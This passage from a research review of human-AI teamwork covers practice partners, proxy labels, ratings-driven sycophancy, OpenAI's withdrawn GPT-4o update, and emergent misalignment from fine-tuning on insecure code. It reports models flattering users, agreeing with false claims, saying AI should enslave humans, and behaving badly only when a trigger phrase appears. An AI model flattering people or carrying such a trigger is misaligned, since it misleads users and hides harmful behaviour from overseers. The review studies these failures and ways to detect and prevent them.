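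In a study with 40 people, the regret-trained agent scored 38% higher than the best previous method in the harder kitchen. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from that of Liang and colleagues' agent, perhaps because both were close to the maximum. The comparison used the version of that agent trained only on simulated games, so the study does not show that well-chosen partners can replace human recordings. It does show that training with them can work better than training with random partners.

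### Partners with human reaction times

Simulated partners also tend to react faster than people can. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, studied this problem in a game where two players land a spacecraft. One controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land it alone.

Their practice partners perceive the game after a delay and act after a further delay, and the two together average 140 to 190 milliseconds. After each action they need another 120 to 150 milliseconds before the next. They also miss small changes in speed and tilt. Each of the 45 partners has its own delays and thresholds. The researchers took these from published measurements of human performance, so they did not need recordings of people playing the game.

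In a small pilot, twenty people played the game alone, and their play was compared with that of the simulated partners. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the limited partners 1.62 times and the partners without limits 6.12 times. On a measure that combines 22 features of play, the limited partners were 4.1 units from people and the unlimited ones 7.4, while two random halves of the human group were typically 1.2 apart. The limits made the partners more human-like, but people still left the controls alone for longer than the limited partners did and varied much more in how long they fired the main engine.

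Agents trained with these partners have no proven advantage yet. They scored about the same as fictitious co-play agents when both were tested with unfamiliar kinds of simulated partner. Delayed partners were the hardest for every agent. The fictitious co-play agents averaged 280 with new partners of the kind they had trained with, but about 183 with delayed ones. Agents trained with delayed partners scored 203 with them. If real people are more like the delayed partners, many agents may do worse with people than their simulated scores suggest. Simmons and colleagues plan to test this in a study with 100 people.

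### When varied partners are not enough

*Beyond Partner Diversity* argues that practising with a wider range of partners does not fully prepare a machine to work with people. No pool can cover all human behaviour, and the possibilities multiply when a second person joins the team. A machine trained with a very broad pool may also learn a safe, fixed way of playing that works tolerably with everyone but does not build on a good pattern of play when one appears. Some good patterns are also so hard to find by trial and error that no practice partner ever learns them.

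The last problem is clearest in a kitchen where three cooks have to pass ingredients along a line. There, two standard learning methods scored 68% and 63% below a simple hand-written passing rule. A cook that puts an onion on the counter gets no reward until the other two have completed their steps, so training rarely reinforces the first step.

The proposed remedy, *influence-based team steering*, adds two rewards. Practice partners earn the first for actions that make a teammate's useful follow-up more likely. If a teammate has a 0.2 probability of picking up an onion within four steps, and placing an onion within reach raises this to 0.5, the partner earns 0.3 before scaling. Directly rewarding handovers was less reliable. Some agents given a handover bonus could get stuck passing items back and forth without making any soup.

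The second reward goes to the final machine. A separate model compares the last 20 steps of play with five practice teams and estimates how closely the current team resembles each. The machine receives a bonus when the resemblance shifts towards teams that scored well. Suppose there are only two practice teams, with quality scores of 1.0 and 0.4. If resemblance to the better team rises from 30% to 60%, and resemblance to the other falls from 70% to 40%, estimated quality rises from 0.58 to 0.76. The bonus is half the increase, 0.09. The machine isn't penalised when quality falls, so it could in principle collect the bonus repeatedly by letting play get worse and then better, but the bonus is small, which limits the incentive.

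Thirty people took part in the study. Ten each played with a machine, and the other 20 played in teams of two people and one machine. Each person or pair played three kitchens with the new agent and with two agents trained only for variety, one of them based on Liang and colleagues' generative model.

| Setting | New agent | Diverse pool | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, passing-line kitchen | 251 | 217 | 174 |
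| Two people, Forced Coordination | 479 | 435 | 423 |

The differences in the table were statistically significant, but the paper reports no significant gain in the other four settings. These results support the narrower claim that guidance helps when useful teamwork is hard to discover by trial. They are weaker evidence about variety in general, because the new agent also practised with a varied pool. The generative method it was compared with had no human recordings, although Liang and colleagues got their best results with them.

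The game also waited for every player to act before moving on, so slow human reactions could not disrupt the teams. Even the new agent scored below the hand-written rule in simulations of the three-cook passing line. People trusted the machine teammates less than the human ones, so a higher score was not enough to gain their trust.

### Matching partners to the data and the risk

If a developer has no human recordings, fictitious co-play is a sensible starting point, because it needs little beyond ordinary self-play. Partners with private preferences are worth adding if the developer can name what people are likely to disagree about. Reaction delays are easy to add for tasks that depend on timing, although their benefit with real people is still unproven.

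A few dozen recordings of people are enough to justify training a generative model that produces partners similar to them. Before relying on recordings, the developer can pair two copies of a model trained to imitate people and compare their result with that of real pairs. Carroll and colleagues' models failed this check in two kitchens, the same two where practising with the models least improved the agents' work with real people. Their recordings also came from the same kitchens in which the agents later worked, so a workplace whose layout often changes might need new recordings each time. None of these studies had thousands of hours of human play, so they don't show whether simulated partners would still help with that much data.

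How often a machine should practise with unusual partners depends partly on how bad it is to fail with one. Suppose 95% of packers behave as expected and 5% often turn away in the middle of a task. Policy A packs 100 boxes an hour with the first group and none with the second. Policy B packs 94 an hour with the first group and 80 with the second.

| Share of unusual partners in practice | Average for policy A | Average for policy B |
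|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in the workplace | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| 20% | 80.0 | 91.2 |

Training with partners in realistic proportions favours policy A, even though it fails completely with one packer in 20. Policy B becomes the better choice once unusual partners make up more than about 7% of practice. With ordinary packers, policy B packs six fewer boxes an hour. That loss is small if a failure means dropped goods or an injury, but it may not be worth accepting if a failure only means a short delay.

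Some methods for building varied pools of partners automatically give priority to difficult ones, and using an adversary takes this further. Both approaches need plausible partners, because a machine that often practises with partners who stand in a corner may learn to do everything itself and get in the way of people who want to help.

Team scores don't always reflect that kind of harm, so developers also need to ask people what working with the machine was like. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 participants rated whether each agent adapted to them, got in their way or frustrated them.

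Nearly all of this evidence comes from one cooking game, where a failed partnership only lowers a score. No practice pool will include everyone who might work beside a real machine. If a machine's failure with an unusual partner could injure someone, the developer also needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on predicting the partner, such as making the packing robot stop whenever a person comes within a set distance.

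## Choosing labels, ratings and fine-tuning examples

Practice partners influence a machine through the situations they create, but recorded data affects it more directly, because the machine learns to reproduce whatever the labels, ratings or example answers contain. The data can therefore set a goal that nobody wrote down. For example, a machine meant to find students in distress may instead find students who shop online, and an assistant meant to be helpful may learn to flatter.

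### Labels that stand in for the real target

A label is the answer the machine learns to predict for each example. Some outcomes leave a clear record, such as whether a patient returned to hospital within 30 days. Others, such as a student's wellbeing or a patient's need for care, do not, so the developer has to train the machine to predict a measurable substitute, called a proxy target.

*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2025) describes several real cases. One team wanted to predict whether car dealers would approve a borrower's financing request. It lacked access to many dealers' decisions, so it predicted credit scores instead. A tool for screening reports of child maltreatment predicted whether a child would later enter foster care or be the subject of another report. Child welfare workers objected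 that these outcomes reflect severe, long-standing maltreatment, whereas they prioritised spotting immediate danger. They rejected the tool where they saw this mismatch.

A poor proxy can be attractive because it is easy to predict. Suppose 200 students need therapy, and 160 of them say they often worry about their mental health. A model identifies 60% of all students who say this. If it does equally well among those who need therapy, it reaches 96 of them. Only 60 of the 200 often shop for groceries online. A second model identifies 77% of online grocery shoppers, so on the same assumption it reaches about 46 students who need therapy, about half as many as the first model despite its higher score.

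In the 2026 version of the paper, Guo, Gotz and Wang tested whether software that trains models quickly pushes people towards such proxies. The 48 participants, all students who had studied machine learning, had to choose a proxy for identifying students whose mental health or academic performance had suffered during the pandemic. For each task they could use one or two of ten survey answers, which gave 55 options. The answers for mental health ranged from worrying about it to frequent hand-washing. The researchers picked the answers so that the more relevant ones were harder to predict.

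After each choice, the software trained a model and reported its sensitivity, the share of positive cases it found. One version of the software recommended the most relevant proxies, judged by how close their wording was to the goal. Another recommended those with the highest sensitivity. A third recommended proxies that no other proxy beat on both relevance and sensitivity, and a fourth made no recommendations. Each participant used two of the four versions.

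People who received recommendations based on sensitivity chose less relevant proxies than people whose software took relevance into account. People who received no recommendations also chose less relevant proxies. This second group tended to start with relevant proxies and then drift towards higher sensitivity scores, probably because sensitivity was the only number on the screen. Participants in all four conditions rated their final choice as moderately relevant, so they don't seem to have noticed the drift.

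The study has some weaknesses. The researchers built the conflict between relevance and sensitivity into both tasks, and the academic task reused the mental health data under different names. They also measured relevance with the same score that two versions of the software displayed. When they used participants' own judgements of relevance instead, the pattern was similar, but the difference between no recommendations and recommendations based on both measures was no longer clearly significant (p = 0.066). Professionals might resist a high score better than students do.

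To check a proxy, a developer can measure the real target carefully for a small sample. Counsellors could interview 100 students, and the developer could compare their judgements with the survey answers. This would show that online shopping is a poor proxy. The same check might not have revealed the problem with the child welfare tool, because a child who later enters foster care may well have been in danger. The workers' objection was about timing, so the check would also have needed to record when the danger began.

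### Ratings that favour agreement

Ratings let a developer train for qualities that are hard to define, such as helpfulness. In the usual method, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A separate *reward model* learns to give each reply a score r, so that the predicted chance of people preferring reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Reinforcement learning then uses these scores as its reward. If raters favour replies that agree with the user, the machine can learn *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with or flattering people when it should correct them.

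Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a small bias among raters can grow. Suppose a user says something false, and raters prefer a reply that agrees to one that corrects it in 55% of comparisons. The agreeing reply then scores ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 higher. In an idealised form of training, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

original probability × e^(βr),

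where β is the strength of the push towards high scores. If the model originally agreed with the false claim 30% of the time, it agrees 54% of the time at β = 5 and 76% at β = 10.

To see how common this bias is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, so training on ratings can also teach a machine to correct people.

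Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. In the example, a penalty of 0.20 would keep agreement at 30%. They prove that a penalty of the right size prevents agreement with false claims from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The method also needs a reliable way to detect false claims and agreement with them, and agreement can be subtle.

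### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish how much each reward counted, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback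 counts for 20% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its launch process and released the update because users had responded well. Their response was weak evidence of safety, because the update had been trained partly to win users' approval. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests and may block a launch over behaviour even when user trials look good.

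### Auditing the ratings

A developer can check the ratings for this problem before training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets. HH-RLHF contains choices by paid crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of an open website, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. A language model identified the claims in each user's message, judged whether they were valid and graded how much each reply agreed with them. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

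| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The first row alone would mislead a developer, because agreeing with a valid claim is usually right. The last row is more worrying because Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. A developer could remove some of the comparisons behind that result or give them less weight.

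Such an audit cannot show what a model will learn from the data. A model may learn to agree with users in general, even if people reward agreement only when the user is right. The audit also covers only human ratings, and many developers now use a language model as the judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to reward sycophancy. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than with instructions that played those values down. Information supplied after training can also increase inappropriate agreement. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised it by 7.0 points on average across 14 models.

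Ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. In one stage, the models learn to imitate example answers, and in a later one they learn from preferences between replies. After the imitation stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after the preference stage. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In one model, SmolLM3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 71.4% to 91.8% during imitation and then stayed there.

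These results don't contradict OpenAI's account, because the three models have only 3 to 8 billion learned weights and their developers did not train them on clicks from a product with hundreds of millions of users. But the results show that a developer who audits only the ratings could miss a large part of the problem.

### Effects on people's judgement

Sycophancy can weaken the judgement of both the machine and the person working with it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a critical AI. Those who used the sycophantic AI rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair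 the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again.

The experiment had no group that received neutral advice or none at all, so it doesn't show whether people would have been better off without the AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group with no AI. Its 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments, charity and public policy after saying which way they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than such people did in the group with no AI. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had expected the opposite.

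This is probably because the chatbot also supplied useful information, since people's accuracy improved on questions with a correct answer. A more sycophantic version weakened the convergence but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot did. The two studies are compatible, because a sycophantic adviser can be better than none and still worse than a frank one. It may also do more harm in a personal quarrel, where the AI knows only one side of the story.

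Satisfaction ratings may not show which adviser is more reliable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers. After these challenges, 81.9% of its answers were correct when it had been told to put accuracy first, compared with 59.6% when it had no special instructions. But people who discussed policy with the accuracy-first version rated it 0.64 points less satisfying and 0.78 points less respectful on five-point scales. The instructions may have changed its tone, so people may have disliked its manner rather than its disagreement. Making the model more sycophantic than usual did not improve its ratings, and participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful. Seeking users' approval therefore doesn't always lead a developer towards more flattery.

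### Whose ratings

Raters also disagree with each other, and a single reward model turns their views into one score. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that "a single default can't capture every preference" among 500 million weekly users.

Suppose a machine writes a summary at the end of each shift. The day team wants 50 words and the night team wants 450. The table gives their ratings out of 10.

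| Length of summary | Day team | Night team | Average if teams are equal | Average if 60% are on days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 9 | 1 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 250 words | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 450 words | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

If the teams are equal in size and the developer trains the machine to match the lengths people ask for, minimising the squared error, it writes 250 words, the average length requested. Everyone rates that 3. Training on the ratings instead avoids this, but if 60% of the raters work days, the machine writes 50 words for everyone, the length that suits the day team, and the night team rates its summaries 1. Telling the machine which team it is writing for would let it earn a 9 from both.

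In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the replies of 21 language models. People who want something else cannot show it if all the replies on offer reflect similar values. To build the Community Alignment dataset, the researchers therefore prompted a model to produce deliberately different replies and collected almost 200,000 comparisons between them.

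Bhattacharjee and colleagues' audit shows how much the source of the ratings can matter. An equal mix of Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment would favour agreement with invalid moral claims by about 10.6 points, a figure that describes neither group of raters. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to the raters alone. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy increases when raters judge replies to their own messages, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer replies that share it, but they have not tested this.

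To find disagreements like the one over summaries, the developer has to record who gave each rating and compare the groups before averaging. In that example, a column of nines and ones would immediately reveal the two teams. The comparison can't reveal the views of people who never rated anything, or a preference that none of the replies satisfied. It can also miss a division missing from the records, such as one between new and experienced staff when the developer has recorded only their shifts.

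### Narrow examples with broad effects

*Fine-tuning* continues training an existing model on a smaller set of examples, often for one job. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* that the effects can spread far beyond that job. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples discussed ethics, people or AI.

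The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to people or plainly harmful. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

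Several comparisons helped narrow down the cause:

- Fine-tuning on secure code produced almost no misaligned answers, so training on code was not enough.
- Fine-tuning on the same flawed code also produced almost none if the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The code alone was therefore not the cause either.
- A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests gave far fewer misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. The model trained on insecure code, by contrast, usually still refused harmful requests.

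The security class result suggests that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly hand over flawed code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) later supported this by identifying a pattern of internal activity normally associated with morally dubious characters in text. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened the pattern. Increasing it artificially made a normal model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better.

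The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in small models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sport. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion learned weights. The same group later found that a model could learn to give bad advice on medicine alone, but only when they added a penalty for changing its behaviour on other topics. Without the penalty, the model learned to behave badly in general, apparently because that was the easier way to fit the examples.

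Some remedies take little effort. Wang and colleagues restored normal behaviour by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred good examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) instead added an instruction to the training examples that asked for the bad behaviour. Because the instruction already accounts for the flawed answers, training changes the model's general character less, and the model behaves much better once the instruction is removed. The security class examples probably worked in the same way. Neither method makes flawed examples safe in general, and the second requires the developer to know what is wrong with them.

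A company that fine-tunes an assistant on its own programmers' work could first scan the code for security flaws. The scan would have caught Betley and colleagues' dataset, but it would also have rejected the harmless version, in which users request the code for a security class, because both contain the same code. Someone has to read each request with its answer to tell them apart, and even that can fail. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a misaligned model can pass on its behaviour to a model trained on innocuous-looking lists of numbers it wrote, if both models started out the same.

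The developer should therefore also test the fine-tuned model on questions unrelated to its job and compare its answers with the original model's. This test would have exposed the misalignment of the model trained on insecure code, but it can miss behaviour that depends on a cue. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the assistant in the training examples wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to about half of the selected questions with the phrase, and to fewer than one in 1,000 without it.

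## Choosing the learning method

After settling the objective and the training data, the developer has to choose a learning method to turn them into behaviour. This choice can matter as much as the other two. In one building game, two methods used the same reward and the same simulated person, but one produced an assistant that did about a quarter of the building, while the other's assistant did almost none.

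### An assistant that learned to do nothing

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets up this comparison in Minecraft, a video game where players place and break blocks. A person and an assistant build a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the plan, which makes this an assistance game. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The two players share a score, which goes up by 1 point when either makes a move that brings the building closer to the plan and down by 1 when either makes a move in the wrong direction.

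In training and the first tests, a program that imitates human builders took the person's place. The researchers trained some assistants with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard form of reinforcement learning, and another with their own method, AssistanceZero, which also learns to predict the plan and the person's next move. The table gives averages over 1,000 rounds with houses the assistants had not seen in training.

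| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 70.8% |
| PPO with memory of earlier moves | 0.0% | 203 | 71.6% |
| PPO without memory | 2.2% | 200 | 72.4% |
| PPO without memory, rewarded only for its own moves | 3.5% | 200 | 74.0% |
| The same, with an extra training signal for choosing the right block | 7.2% | 191 | 74.1% |
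| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 | 79.8% |

Only the first two PPO assistants had the same shared reward as AssistanceZero, so the cleanest comparison is between AssistanceZero's 27% and their roughly 2%. The other two had help that changed the objective. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that one of these changes could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded only for its own moves may gain by keeping the person from building. AssistanceZero also trained for longer, about 8.2 million steps against 4.9 million according to the paper's settings. Longer training would probably not have fixed PPO's poor results, because it had already settled on building very little.

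The rewards early in PPO training explain why. Suppose a right block earns 1, a wrong block loses 1, and one in ten of an untrained assistant's blocks is right. Placing a block then earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, while standing still earns 0, so training makes building less likely. Later, an assistant that has watched the person lay half a wall might guess the next block correctly 80% of the time and earn 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. But an assistant that has almost stopped building rarely places a block even then, so it rarely gets the reward that would teach it to build.

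The shared reward makes the problem worse because it also depends on the person's moves. If the assistant places a wrong block just as the person places a right one, the total is 0, the same as if neither had moved. PPO has to learn from this noisy score both what the finished house will look like and which block to place next.

### Separating prediction from planning

AssistanceZero learns these two things separately. Its neural network has four outputs:

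- the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house;
- the probability of each possible next move by the person;
- the total reward to expect from the current position;
- the assistant's own policy.

During training, the program compares the first output with the real plan, so the assistant gets feedback on all 1,100 grid positions even when it has built nothing. A search procedure then uses the predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves, and the policy learns to choose the moves that did well in the search. If the network gives brick an 80% chance at some position, the search can value a brick there at about 0.6 before the assistant has placed one.

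AssistanceZero trains with access to the real plans, which basic PPO doesn't use, but this alone does not explain the gap between them. The researchers also trained versions of PPO to predict the plan as a side task, and none built more than 2.8% of the house. Prediction was useful in AssistanceZero, which uses it to choose actions.

The search helped mainly by training the policy. With the search turned off after training, the policy alone still built 27.3% of the house. Without memory, AssistanceZero built nothing useful, because the assistant has to infer the plan from the person's earlier moves. PPO did no better with memory than without, which suggests that it never learned to infer the plan.

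Sixteen people then played with an AssistanceZero assistant that was trained with a better human model, which combines imitation with planning. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an experienced human player. On a five-point scale, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation assistant's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Players were impressed that it learned from corrections, often removing the other misplaced blocks after someone broke one or two.

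The study had no PPO assistant, so the comparison between the two reinforcement learning methods comes only from simulation. The imitation assistant learned to help from only nine recorded sessions with an expert, and more recordings might have improved it. All the participants had also already built the house once, which may have made their moves easier to interpret than those of someone working from a new plan.

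### How self-play settles on arbitrary signals

In Minecraft, the assistant had to work out one person's plan. Conventions pose a different problem, and the developer can address it by changing self-play as well as varying the practice partners.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without talking, and they are paid only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1.0 and the tenth pays 0.9.

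In self-play, both copies of the machine learn to pull the same 1.0 lever, say the third. Another training run might settle on the seventh. Machines from separate runs match one time in nine, so their average score is about 0.11.

*Other-play* trains the machine with a copy of itself, but randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game for the copy. The nine 1.0 levers are interchangeable, so when the machine pulls the third, its partner may pull any of the nine, and the third lever earns only 0.11 on average in training. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent, so relabelling doesn't affect it, and pulling it always earns 0.9. Every machine trained with other-play therefore chooses the 0.9 lever, which gives up 0.1 with a copy of itself but gains 0.79 with a stranger.

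The researchers also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own. They use shared tokens to give each other hints about colour or number, and try to play the cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5. Three wrong plays end the game. Other-play shuffles the colours because they are interchangeable.

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play machine and one with a self-play machine. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play machine and 9.15 with the self-play machine. They made three wrong plays, which loses the game, in 45% of games with the other-play machine and 85% with the self-play machine. The self-play machine came from earlier work, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gap.

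Other-play requires someone to list which things are interchangeable, and some arbitrary conventions still work when those things are relabelled. One of the Hanabi machines used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping red and blue doesn't change that convention, but a new partner couldn't know it.

### Ignoring what a partner's move might mean

*Off-belief learning* prevents such codes without a list of interchangeable parts. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, explain it with a game in which Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. Alice has three kinds of move:

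- set a lamp to on or off as a signal, at no charge;
- remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, which costs the team 5;
- end the game for a reward of 1.

If the game continues, Bob can stop and gain 0.5, or he can guess, gaining 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong.

Self-play produces a code, such as "on" for cat. Two players who share the code score 10, but about half of training runs settle on the opposite code, so partners trained separately average roughly 0.

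With off-belief learning, each player interprets past moves as if the partner had made them at random, but expects sensible play from now on. Bob therefore treats the lamp as randomly set, so he learns nothing about the pet from it. A guess would earn 0 on average, so he would stop for 0.5. Alice can expect 0.5 from using the lamp, 1 from ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes it.

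Alice must expect Bob to play sensibly in future. If she expected him to act at random after she removed the barrier, she would expect removing it to earn about −4.8 on average, so she would end the game for 1 instead. An older method that treats all of a partner's play as random did end the game.

Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning has only one solution for a given starting assumption, so separate training runs should arrive at the same policy. Developers can also repeat the process to train a level-2 machine, which interprets past moves as if a level-1 machine had made them, and so on. If its partner avoids an apparently useful move, for instance, a level-2 machine can infer that the partner knows a reason to avoid it. Repeating the process brings conventions back, but in the same order in every training run.

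The researchers tested these machines on Hanabi, with partners that included a program trained to imitate human players.

| Training method | With a copy of itself | With a separately trained machine | With the imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

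The self-play machines used different networks, so their row is only roughly comparable with the others. Level 1 uses only literal information, without any conventions, and still scores almost 21. But when paired with the imitation of human players, it scores lower than level 4, probably because people's hints mean more than their literal content.

In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) looked for this extra meaning in 425 games with human players. For every card played, they calculated how likely it was to fail if the player had relied only on the literal hints and the visible cards. The cards failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. The gap was 1.6 points for level-1 machines and 21.7 for level-5 machines. It shows that partners' choices conveyed more than their literal content, but does not measure how much more. The games came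 from a website whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players may depend less on conventions.

Removing arbitrary codes can also leave partners with nothing to coordinate on. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1.0, other-play could do no better than choosing at random, which averages 0.1. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes that partners in such cases coordinate on whatever they are both attending to.

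### Language models that have to coordinate with strangers

Language models can play a game from a written description without practice, but they can make the same mistake as agents trained by self-play. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had several models play the cat-and-dog game. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that neither code was better than the other, then used "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code natural and guessed wrong. Some much smaller models removed the barrier. When the researchers gave all the models the same written principles for coordinating with strangers, they consistently removed the barrier and earned the safe 5.

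Newer models have done much better when they can write and test a program instead of choosing each move directly. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models two hours to write a program for working with unknown partners. The models could test each draft only with copies of itself. In six kitchens from a harder version of Overcooked, programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote in separate sessions averaged between 137 and 211 points when they played together. Machines trained with other-play in separate runs never averaged more than 62.

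The goal in the instructions mattered too. When the researchers asked for a program that would score as high as possible with a copy of itself, the more capable models produced programs with more specialised conventions, and those programs lost more points with unfamiliar partners.

In Hanabi, the programs scored below off-belief learning when they played with one another, perhaps because it is hard to write code that tracks everything a long game implies. The researchers therefore trained a neural network by self-play and added a penalty for departing from the program's moves. When paired with bots trained on human games, the best of these networks scored 21.75, while off-belief learning scored 19.70. None of these tests included people. Separate sessions also share the same general training, which may help their programs agree, although GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens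 when asked.

### Hand-written rules against learned policies

People can also write a machine's policy themselves. The herding experiment by bin Kamruddin and colleagues compared the two learned policies described earlier with a rule-based one. All three used the same model of human movement, so they differed only in how they chose which animal to go after next. Twenty-two of the 62 participants worked with the rule-based machine and 20 with each of the learned ones.

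The researchers derived the rules from watching people play. The machine first chooses the animal whose direction from the centre of the pen is closest to its own. After penning that animal, it chooses the next one the same way. If two animals lie in nearly the same direction, it goes for the farther one and collects the nearer one on the way back. A version for teams also favours animals that are far from the partner. In earlier games with one player and three animals, the rules predicted the order in which people chose the animals in about 79% of rounds.

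The rule-based machine behaved most like the people in earlier human pairs. On the scale from 0 to 1, its paths scored 0.069 higher than those of the machine that had practised with the rules and 0.118 higher than those of the self-play machine. With five animals, its choices of target scored 0.029 and 0.060 higher, respectively. With three or four animals, the differences in choices were smaller, and one was not statistically significant.

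The participants' own paths, by contrast, did not vary reliably with their partner. Their choices did vary when there were five animals. People who worked with the rule-based machine chose more typically than those whose partner had practised with the rules. People paired with the self-play machine, the least human-like of the three, did not differ reliably from either group, so a less human-like partner did not simply make people behave less typically.

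This experiment measured how closely the teams resembled human pairs, and the rules had an advantage because they came from human play in the same task. It did not compare how quickly the teams penned the animals, so it cannot show which policy made the best teammate. It also provides little evidence for comparing learning methods, because the two learned policies differed only in their practice partner.

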